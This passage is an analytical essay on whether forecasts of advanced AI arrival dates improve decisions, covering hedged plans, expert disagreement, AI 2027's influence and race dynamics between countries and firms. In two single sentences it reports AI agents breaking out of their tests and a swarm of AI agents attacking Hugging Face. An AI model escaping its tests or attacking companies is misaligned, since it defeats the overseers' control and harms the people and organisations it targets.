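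He connects this experience to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that society can easily change a technology when it is new, but doesn't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", because the technology is entrenched. Collingridge's main answer was to make decisions that are easy to correct. He favoured technologies whose faults show up quickly and cost little to fix, and wanted society to keep several options open. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

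Supporters of timelines research might say that better forecasts offer a way out of the dilemma by supplying information early, but Brundage thinks this argument has only a little merit. Collingridge's problem was ignorance of the harm a technology would do, and knowing when it will arrive does not reveal that harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* considers the problems of knowledge and control separately and finds that risks tend to be harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. General-purpose AI has capabilities of this kind.

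But Collingridge's remedy of correcting mistakes as they appear depends on timing more than it seems to, because corrections take time and the date advanced AI arrives determines how much time there is. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a rule, see how it works and amend it. It can go through that cycle five times if advanced AI is ten years away, but only once if advanced AI is three years away. If the government gets only one attempt, it has to work out much more in advance.

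### Elmore on fragile plans

Holly Elmore wrote in April 2025 that people had known for at least two years that an AI catastrophe was too likely and too close, so it was time to work on solutions. She thinks a plan that depends on every small change in the forecast is "probably too finicky" to be worth pursuing, and that her own campaign for a pause is right no matter how quickly AI is improving. But she also said that a careful estimate could be worth making, for planning and for persuading others.

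She has also seen forecasts make people's plans worse. Some gave up projects that might have done the most good in 2029, then spent months looking for faster ones, which were often worse even over the shorter period. They acted as if work unfinished by the forecast's median date would count for nothing.

For example, suppose a project does one unit of good in its first year, two in its second, three in its third and four in its fourth. If AI arrives after three years, the project will have done six units. Someone who drops it, spends six months searching and then finds a project that does two units a year will have done only five. If three years is her median forecast, there is about an even chance that AI will arrive later, and the original project's lead would then be larger.

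Commenters replied that even a campaign for a pause depends on timing. One wanted to know how soon to expect accidents that would alarm the public, and how fast campaigners should spend their money. Another cited Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest and a pause would matter most. Elmore answered that trying to time the campaign was too clever, and that the idea of a pause would gain more support the longer people had to consider it.

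They disagree about politics more than about AI. If campaigners' influence grows as they use it, they should start now, whenever advanced AI will arrive, but if using it depletes it, a forecast of the decisive moment could be very valuable. A third commenter quoted research finding that US presidents who get laws through Congress tend to get more through afterwards. This supports Elmore's view, though those presidents had already won something and campaigners for a pause have not yet.

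### Adding a hedged plan

The foundation director from the earlier example had two plans. Suppose someone suggests a third, which funds some urgent safety work and some doctorates. In either case, it does nearly as well as the best plan.

| Plan | AI comes early (40%) | AI comes late (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | 5 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Slow training | 1 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Hedged plan | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
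| The best plan in each case | 5 | 6 | 5.6 |

The director should choose the hedged plan, which scores 5.1 without further information. Perfect information would raise the score to 5.6, so that information is now worth 0.5, down from 1.6.

An imperfect forecast loses even more of its value. The crash programme beats the hedged plan only if the chance of early AI is above 5/6 (about 83%), and slow training beats it only if the chance is below 1/8 (12.5%). The director starts by putting the chance at 40%, and the forecaster who is right 70% of the time can move her only to 61% or 22%. She would keep the hedged plan either way, so the forecast's value falls from 0.58 to zero.

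To be worth anything, a forecast has to take her outside that range. If q is its accuracy, a "late" forecast will do so when

0.4(1 − q) / [0.4(1 − q) + 0.6q] < 1/8

which requires q to be above about 82%. An "early" forecast won't change her plan unless q is above about 88%. Even a forecaster who is right 90% of the time is worth only 0.16 to her, compared with 1.26 when she had two plans. The date matters as much to the world as it did before, but one good hedge has removed most of her reasons to pay for a forecast.

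### Policies that opponents agree on

Some AI policy plans are robust to timing, and people with opposite forecasts agree on some of them. In November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* listed what two groups of writers agreed on. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and think people will outperform it at many jobs for at least 50 years.

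Both groups want companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test AI systems, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They want governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for any company that secretly uses AI to speed up its AI research. They also oppose letting today's AI systems control nuclear weapons or other critical systems.

One of their shared predictions was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looked doubtful by September 2026, when AI solved a major open problem in mathematics. But the case for audits and whistleblower protection never depended on this prediction, as one would hope of a robust policy.

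They agreed less on how much to rely on alignment, meaning training AI to behave as people intend. The AI Futures Project's writers consider it extremely important for AI that outperforms people, because they expect other safeguards to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor trust those safeguards more. How much a government should spend on alignment in the next five years therefore depends partly on whose forecast it believes. Both groups thought it important to find out which future was coming, and were working together on measurements to help people tell.

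Some researchers at RAND have proposed robust plans for countries. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and on keeping its long-term options open, instead of trying to win a race or slow one down. Sarma and colleagues recommend plans that suit many scenarios, with specific responses tied to events that governments can observe.

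Such triggers let a government plan without committing to a date. For instance, it might promise to tighten security rules once AI reaches a certain score on a hacking test. But if new rules take 18 months to put in place, the trigger has to occur at least 18 months before the danger does. To choose such a trigger, the government has to forecast how fast AI will improve afterward, which is a smaller question than when advanced AI will arrive but still a question about timing.

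### Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, recommends hedging for a different reason. Brundage doubts that the date makes much difference to what people should do, so in his view even perfect information about it would be worth little. Ord thinks the date makes a large difference and that perfect information would be worth a lot, but that nobody can know the date well enough to plan around a single period.

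Ord gives two reasons for spreading probability over many years. The first is that well-informed people disagree. In January 2025, Dario Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for AI that could do all remote work. Someone who holds a narrow range must be nearly sure that experts whose estimates fall outside it are wrong, even though they are about as well informed as she is and many draw on evidence from fields she can't judge.

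The second reason is that the experts are unsure themselves. When Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave distributions in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of remote workers, their medians were far apart but the curves overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks averaging the three is a reasonable approach. Each of the leading estimates that Epoch AI collected that year had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Ord's own distribution, with a median of 2038, is about as wide as the disagreement among the experts.

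The forecasts are averaged separately for each year. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of advanced AI by 2030 at 60%, 30% and 6%. The average is 32%, and someone who adopts it treats the three as equally likely to be right. She could reasonably give more weight to forecasters with better records. Since 2024, people who expected fast progress have had the better record, so this would shift her distribution earlier more than it would narrow it.

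Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to pick whichever date they like because experts consider it credible, which he compares to a mayor hearing that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until advanced AI is upon us, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

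He wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too much on that possibility and neglecting projects that take five years or more. His essay appeared nearly a decade after the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If advanced AI takes until 2035, it could arrive under a different president, from different companies, after China has had 13 years to respond to American limits on chip exports. Plans that rely on today's details would do badly then. Safety advocates could also have lost credibility by that time if they had spent years warning that advanced AI was about to arrive.

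Ord's example of a slow project is writing a book, which takes about five years to have its effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It is still the better choice if, before that discount, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best faster project. If work done now is worth twice as much because so few people are doing it, the book has to be 2.5 times as good. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, and guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

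One reader doubted that the field was preparing for early AI as well as Ord believed. Apart from work on alignment, the reader had seen almost no research reports that covered how to solve the problem at hand if AI came soon. Ord says it is hard to know what everyone is working on, so neither of them can settle the point.

Ord wrote before METR assessed Anthropic and before the AI Futures Project forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. For someone who now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 50%, a book loses half its value and has to be twice as good as the alternative, even before she considers how few people are working on the problem. The new forecast also tests Ord's claim that the uncertainty will last. If the forecast is right, forecasters will have narrowed the date considerably, but only about a year ahead, too late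 for most of the projects on his list.

### What a hedge costs

The foundation's hedged plan did well because of the favorable scores assumed for it. Suppose instead that the director divides her budget in half, and each half does half as much good as the whole would. She gets 3 points if AI comes early and 4.5 if it comes late, for an average of 3.9, which is slightly worse than putting everything into slow training. Perfect information would again be worth 1.6 points, and the 70% accurate forecast would be worth 0.58.

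The hedge would score 4.5 and 5.5 only if half the money did roughly 60–75% as much good as all of it. This is quite plausible for a large foundation, which funds the best projects first and gets less from each extra dollar. It is less plausible for a student, who can't easily take half a job and half a degree. Small changes in the hedge's scores also affect the value of forecasts. If it scored 4 and 5, the director should still choose it, but perfect information would be worth 1.0 and the 70% accurate forecast would again have a small value, 0.06.

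Collingridge knew that flexibility has drawbacks. Many small power stations are easier to change than a few large ones, but Genus and Stirling note that society gives up economies of scale by building them. Collingridge also described a trap in hedging by building extra capacity, which he called the "hedging circle". Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build to meet it. Consumers adjust to the extra supply, so demand grows and the forecast seems to have been right. A regulator who builds power lines for the fastest AI forecast could fall into the same trap if cheap and plentiful power attracts the data centres.

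Some choices can't be hedged, such as whether to publicise AGI's dangers, because a warning can't be partly given or taken back. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022), a reply to Brundage, lists strategies that look better if AGI arrives before 2030 and others that look better if it arrives later. simeon_c was 60% confident that avoiding publicity about the dangers made more sense if AGI would come early, because publicity might draw governments into a race that they would otherwise join too late to matter. If AGI would come later, governments would learn of its power anyway, so advocates might as well warn them.

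That advice applied only if governments didn't yet know much about AGI, which is no longer true now that the heads of AI companies publicly call for a slowdown. The right answer therefore depended on what governments knew as well as on the date. Another of simeon_c's examples holds up better. A funder wants a certain organisation to exist, but the available founders are good rather than ideal. She should probably wait a couple of years for better founders if AGI is 15 years away, but fund the ones she has if it is five years away.

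### Choosing a hedge

The director could choose her hedged plan only because she had probabilities to average with. Some planners try to do without probabilities. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes one such method, Robust Decision Making, in which planners use software to generate thousands of scenarios and look for policies that do well in almost all of them.

A simple rule of this kind is to choose the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. The crash programme could fall as much as 3 points short of the best plan, slow training 4 points, and the hedged plan only 0.5, so the hedged plan is the best choice under this rule whatever the chance of early AI. But the director still has to decide which scenarios to include. One in which AI arrives next month would count as much as any other, so she would have to judge whether it was likely enough to include.

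That is still a judgement about probability, though an easy one. The hedged plan has the highest average at any chance of early AI between 12.5% and 83%, so the director doesn't need to know whether the figure is 30% or 50%. People who want to hedge often need only a rough forecast, and rough forecasts already exist.

Deciding how much to favour early or late dates is harder. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees with Ord about broad timelines but would give somewhat more weight to early dates. Delaney suggests planning around the 30th percentile, the year by which there is a 30% chance that advanced AI has arrived. On Ord's distribution that would be around 2033, five years before his median. One of Delaney's reasons is that people can more easily switch from a plan for early AI to one for late AI than the reverse, because if AI is late they will have time to switch. Slow projects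 such as building a community are an exception.

The answer also depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Delaney points out that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in unusually early arrivals, so someone trying to prevent it should concentrate on those. If catastrophe is very likely, the worlds in which humanity survives are probably those where AI arrives late, so work aimed at late arrivals might achieve more. Two people with the same timeline could therefore disagree about whether to focus on early or late arrivals, and a better forecast wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

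### Coarse and fine distinctions

Most people in this argument agree that some differences in timing matter. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on Elmore's post that people talk about timelines far too much, but that the difference between two years, five years, 20 years and much longer does affect decisions. He thinks finer distinctions often don't, and that the evidence is too weak to do much more than put a decent probability on each category. Similarly, the commenter who criticised Brundage's list thought it was useful to learn whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1% or more than 10%, but much less useful to learn whether it was one third or two thirds.

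Even some large differences may change fewer decisions than one would expect. Kokotajlo told Ajeya Cotra that he sometimes doubted whether persuading everyone to move their median from 2050 to 2032 would matter much, since people choose what to work on mostly by what suits them, what seems solvable and what others neglect. Cotra replied that an 18-year change would affect what Open Philanthropy funded, and that many people early in their careers would and should change their plans, though she agreed that the effect on others might be surprisingly small.

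How much a small change in a forecast matters depends partly on how wide the distribution is. A commenter on simeon_c's post argued that moving a median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. That is roughly true of broad distributions. If all of Ord's dates moved two years later, his probability of transformative AI by 2038 would fall from 50% to about 41%. But Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 is much steeper in the near term, and the same delay would cut his probability by 2030 from 50% to 27%.

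Suppose the director has only her original two plans and starts with a 50% chance of early AI, so she chooses the crash programme. If the chance falls to 41% and she ignores the change, she loses about 0.1 points by not switching to slow training. If it falls to 27%, she loses 1.1 points. If she also had the hedged plan, she would choose it at all three probabilities, so she would lose nothing by ignoring the change.

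A two-year difference also matters more as the date gets closer. Someone who expects advanced AI in about 20 years can treat 20 and 22 as the same. For someone who thinks it could arrive in one year or three, the longer wait is three times as long, and could leave enough time to train new staff instead of relying on existing staff.

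## Whether forecasts have changed decisions, and the harm they can do

The foundation director and the grid regulator are invented, but real people have been able to plan with published AI timelines for more than ten years. If forecasts improve decisions, some of those decisions should be on record. In 2022 Miles Brundage, who thought timelines were overrated, said he would change his mind if he saw several cases in which people had sensibly changed their plans because of timelines work and could not have justified the change from older evidence, such as surveys in which experts called AGI this century plausible.

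Few claims that a forecast was influential come with evidence that it led to a better plan. It is fairly easy to show that someone read a forecast, harder to show that it changed a plan, and harder still to show that the new plan was better.

### The dispute over results

Marcus Abramovitch, the former top-ranked Manifold forecaster who estimated forecasting grants at nearly $100 million, argued in 2026 that the money had produced no tangible gains. He could find no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision, whereas animal welfare donors can point to hens that no longer live in cages and donors to one malaria charity can point to about 200,000 lives saved. He added that if forecasts were so useful, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, but they had mostly paid for platforms and tools. He thinks forecasting survives because people enjoy it and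 because it has become part of effective altruism's culture.

The comparison is a little unfair. A malaria net protects a child directly, while research works only through other people's decisions, and think tanks also struggle to show what their research achieved. This explains why the benefits of forecasting would be hard to see, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that forecasting research had informed some very important decisions. He disclosed at the start that his institute depends on grants of the kind Abramovitch wants to end. He conceded that the impact had fallen far short of what he had long hoped for, that typical experts and superforecasters had disappointed him on AI capabilities, and that it was still difficult to match forecasts about policies to what decision-makers needed. He was unsure whether the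 research would have enough impact in future.

Another participant noticed that Rosenberg's reply contained almost nothing besides AI examples. On this view, forecasting should compete for money with everything else AI safety funders could pay for, and Rosenberg broadly agreed.

### Uses that outsiders can check

Rosenberg's best-documented example is Coefficient Giving's call for proposals for better tests of AI systems. He says the institute's 2022 tournament partly inspired the call. The forecasters had predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests, and progress on those tests turned out to have little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact. Coefficient Giving told the institute that these findings had played a role. In the call, it cites the tournament as an example of how debate rarely leads to much agreement.

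So forecasting research contributed to a grant programme, though only the funder knows how much. The funder used a finding about disagreement, and the tournament's dates for advanced AI had no visible influence. This is a documented success for forecasting, but not the kind of case Brundage asked for.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours offers a closer example of a forecast changing a decision. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it announced that from 2025 it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on AGI. It gave three reasons: companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, the risks were significant, and people had done fairly little to reduce them. The first reason is about timing, and a survey showing only that AGI might come this century would not have supported it.

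This is a documented case of an organisation changing its plans partly because of a forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. It is still unclear whether the new plan is better. The charity accepted that it might reach less of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its impact on AI, and said it would reassess the plan. Its staff could also see how fast AI was improving, so forecasts deserve only part of the credit or blame for the change.

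Rosenberg's claim that timelines drive a huge number of career decisions is plausible. Trevor Levin's published calculation about graduate school shows how timelines can affect such a decision, and Holly Elmore has met people who ruled out a doctorate because of timelines. But nobody seems to have followed people who changed course and compared them with similar people who didn't.

Outsiders can't check the most important claims about forecasts changing decisions. Rosenberg says the institute has informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards more capable models require, and has advised senior US national security officials. The work is confidential, so the institute has shown the details mainly to its funders. A critic replied that companies may ignore these policies, and that superforecasters who put the chance of AI causing extinction at about 1% could have weakened the policies. So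 even if outsiders could confirm that a forecast changed a policy, they still wouldn't know whether it improved the policy.

As a partial remedy, someone involved in a platform for social science forecasts suggested that people who know of such private projects pool their examples and estimate the projects' effects. She was confident that the organisations interested in forecasts together spend more than $100 billion a year, but expected most of them to do nothing substantial with the forecasts.

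### What *AI 2027* changed

*AI 2027* has had more publicity than any other AI forecast. Within a few weeks almost a million people had visited its website, and team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read it. Vance had said so himself in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. When Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know.

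Two readers drew opposite conclusions from that answer. One thought *AI 2027* had failed completely, because Vance still seemed to treat a pause mainly as something that might make America lose its race with China. The other thought that getting a vice president to treat a pause as conceivable was an immense success for one piece of writing. Neither named a decision that had changed, and although it is documented that Vance read *AI 2027*, no effect on policy has been documented.

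One small effect of *AI 2027* that is easier to trace is new funding for similar work. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, announced a $30,000 grant to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team at the Center for Future Generations writes scenarios like those of the AI Futures Project and explains them to European policymakers. According to the announcement, the scenario's reception in the United States had encouraged the funders.

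Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the *AI 2027* scenario had spread further than the team expected and had, he thought, advanced the discussion. The following month he testified before a Senate subcommittee, putting the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked for far more transparency, and for the leading companies to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from around half to, say, 10%. *AI 2027* may have helped him get the invitation. But he had also worked at OpenAI, and an attack on the company Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents that summer had given senators a more immediate reason to hear from him.

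Some readers judge the scenario by how closely events have followed it. FutureSearch, a company that contributed to its timelines forecast, lists several parallels in *AI 2027 Update*. For example, in the scenario an AI becomes a skilled hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported something similar about its Mythos model in April 2026. FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to score for accuracy. Good parallels are a reason to take the authors seriously, but they don't show that the scenario made anyone better prepared.

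### Telling the public a date

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether reading that advanced AI will arrive soon makes people more worried about it or more willing to support policies to deal with it. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that, according to experts, AI able to replace workers in a wide range of professions would arrive by a particular year, which was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no date. Everyone then estimated when automation would reach their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

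The main result of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) is that earlier dates generally did not increase concern or support for any of these three policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a date, they found somewhat more concern about unemployment than in the group that hadn't, but no difference in policy preferences. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 version raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because people found it more believable. That doesn't establish that the 2060 version worried people more than the 2026 version did, because two similar effects can fall on either side of the threshold for significance.

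If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. A comparison between two groups that large has about an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of 0.16 standard deviations. So a short text naming an early date probably has no large effect on the average American, though the study could have missed a slight one. The study was about jobs rather than catastrophe, and it did not test whether a more credible source would have changed the result.

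In September 2026 members of Congress reacted much more strongly to a warning that gave a date. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Semafor described growing consensus behind a bipartisan Senate bill on catastrophic risks.

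The date was only one part of the warning. Coxon had given up his shares in the company to speak, current employees backed him up, and AI agents had recently broken out of their tests. We therefore can't tell whether "by the end of the decade" had more effect than "soon" would have had. House leaders also showed little urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the election.

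### How accurate news can leave everyone worse off

A lone decision-maker can protect herself from a forecast by ignoring it. Two rivals don't have the same protection, because neither can make the other ignore it.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to develop AI carefully or to race. They think there is a 30% chance that advanced AI comes early. The table gives one country's score, using invented numbers:

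| When AI comes | This country's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Careful | 5 | 0 |
| Early | Race | 7 | 2 |
| Late | Careful | 5 | 5 |
| Late | Race | 3 | 3 |

Without a forecast, both countries should be careful. Each then scores 5, while a country that raced alone would average only 4.2 (0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3). Whatever the rival does, racing is better only if the chance of early AI is above 50%.

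Now suppose a perfect forecast becomes public. If AI is coming late, nothing changes. If it is coming early, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each scores 2. Each country's average score falls from 5 to 4.1 (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 5), so perfect information is worth −0.9 to each.

If one country could learn the date in secret, it would average 5.6 and its rival 3.5. So each has a reason to buy a forecast that would hurt both if they shared it. A single government in charge of both countries would keep them careful at either date, so the forecast would be useless to it but harmless.

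The harm depends on what people believe about the danger as well as the date. If racing alone were so risky that it scored 4 instead of 7, neither country would gain by racing while its rival was careful, although each would still have to trust the other. An agreement that both could enforce would also remove the harm. The AI Futures Project proposed roughly this in its July 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*, which calls for the United States and China to slow down together and verify each other's compliance.

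Stuart Armstrong and colleagues included a similar problem in their 2016 model of an AI race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes. Each firm has a level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which firms know no one's capability, not even their own, with races in which they know only their own and races in which they know everyone's.

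Suppose two firms care only about winning safely, and each has a capability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If they know neither capability, working through the model gives a safety level of 0.5 for both. If they know both, the weaker firm drops safety altogether to keep up, and the stronger one can maintain a safety level only as high as its lead, which averages one third. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

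These firms learn about each other rather than about when advanced AI will arrive, but published forecasts often contain both kinds of information. For example, METR's assessment of Anthropic changed many people's timelines, and rivals also learned from it how much faster the company was improving its models.

More recent models suggest that better information about rivals can make a race safer. Firms in Armstrong's model choose once, while those in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) watch each other and can respond. In that model, a delay in seeing a rival's progress can prolong the race, even forever, and doubts about whether the rival is rational are even more harmful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also includes such a delay, because AI companies keep their newest systems private for a time. Better information can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether firms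 can use it to stop together.

### Whether forecasts have fed a race

At a House hearing in June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic told members of Congress that companies might be able to build AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on the hearing, describes most of what followed as talk of beating China. One member said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for the rest of the world. Others asked serious questions about AI that does its own research.

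Clark's date is probably not to blame. The committee had called the hearing "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and Clark opened by saying that America could win. Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for years before *AI 2027* came out. An early date gives people who were already hurrying to win that contest another reason to hurry.

Forecasts could also draw in private money. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls such scenarios "practically marketing materials" that help OpenAI and Anthropic raise huge sums. The lead contact for one paper on AI progress had worried about this before publishing, but later reported that it had not happened. The venture capitalists who took the paper seriously mostly wanted to back small firms that build products on existing models, and the share price of the chipmaker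 Nvidia didn't visibly rise. This is one person's impression, and people who wanted to race to build advanced AI might not have said so. Still, company leaders tell investors their own dates directly, so an outside forecast probably adds little to what they raise.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that news about rivals may be more dangerous than news about risk. Players in the experiment could take unsafe steps that moved them ahead faster but added to their own risk. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, rather than on the size of the risk or their general appetite for it. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one. Since players didn't know when it would end, the experiment can't show how they would have acted if told it would end early.

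### When the named year passes

Marcus wrote his article after the *AI 2027* team had moved its dates later during 2025. He pointed out that even Kokotajlo no longer expected AGI this decade. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had already added a note to *AI 2027* in November, nearly eight months after publication, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

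A title like "AI 2027" will usually look wrong even if the forecast is good. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but his forecast gave a nearly three in four chance that advanced AI would arrive later, so a scenario called "AI 2028" would probably have looked wrong too. "AI 2027" could have avoided some of this problem by showing readers the range of years first.

After postponing its dates, the team moved them earlier again in 2026. Anyone who dismissed the team in 2025 for forecasting dates that were too early should have reconsidered within a year. But frequent changes in both directions can make a forecaster look unreliable to people who don't follow the reasons.

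There is only a little evidence that people lose credibility when the dates they predict are extreme or prove wrong. A senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that extreme predictions like Coxon's usually undermine the credibility of whoever brings them. The lawmaker nevertheless supported a special committee on AI.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team now wants its scenarios to use different years because it is uncertain about timing. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody slowed down, but a deal delays it by ten years. Varying the years is a sensible response to the problem, but someone who saw only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

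### Panic and abandoned projects

Elmore says that timelines can be very frightening to newcomers without helping them do anything. She is also the main source of evidence for the harm described earlier, in which people drop good long projects to look for faster but worse ones. She runs an organisation that depends on volunteers and has seen this happen, but she hasn't counted how often.

Levin replied that forecasts only sometimes cause panic. A specific forecast can help someone who vaguely feels that disaster is inevitable, and timelines models sometimes give later dates than those people mention at AI companies and San Francisco parties. If Levin is right, a careful forecast could calm people and save some of the long projects. Menon and Zhang found no sign of panic, but they questioned ordinary adults, who are much less likely than Elmore's volunteers to rearrange their lives around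 a date.

### Convenient dates

Officials can also choose whichever date suits them. The clearest case is a budget speech that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave in May 2025. She said that AI had once seemed likely to approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*). She then argued that the next EU budget would have to respond fast.

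More than 70 scientists asked the European Commission President to withdraw her claim about AI, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Their letter, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), says that after a lengthy process the Commission disclosed that it had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All three lead companies that profit when people expect rapid progress.

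Her sources were poor, but the forecast has held up better than the letter suggested. By September 2026 AI had solved a major open problem in mathematics. Whether that counts as approaching human reasoning depends on the definition, and she didn't give one. She also said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the budget period, which is a reason for a flexible budget whether AI arrives in 2026 or 2050.

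Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such speculation has already shaped policy and spending. They cite a plan in which the Commission expects new models to bring a leap towards AGI, and an in-house AI project costing about €7 million over three years. They also mention nearly €200 million in cloud contracts, but the Commission paid that between 2020 and 2024, before the speech. The plan's wording shows that company leaders' expectations can end up in official documents. It is weaker evidence against publishing careful forecasts, because the Commission named three executives and no independent forecaster in its disclosure.
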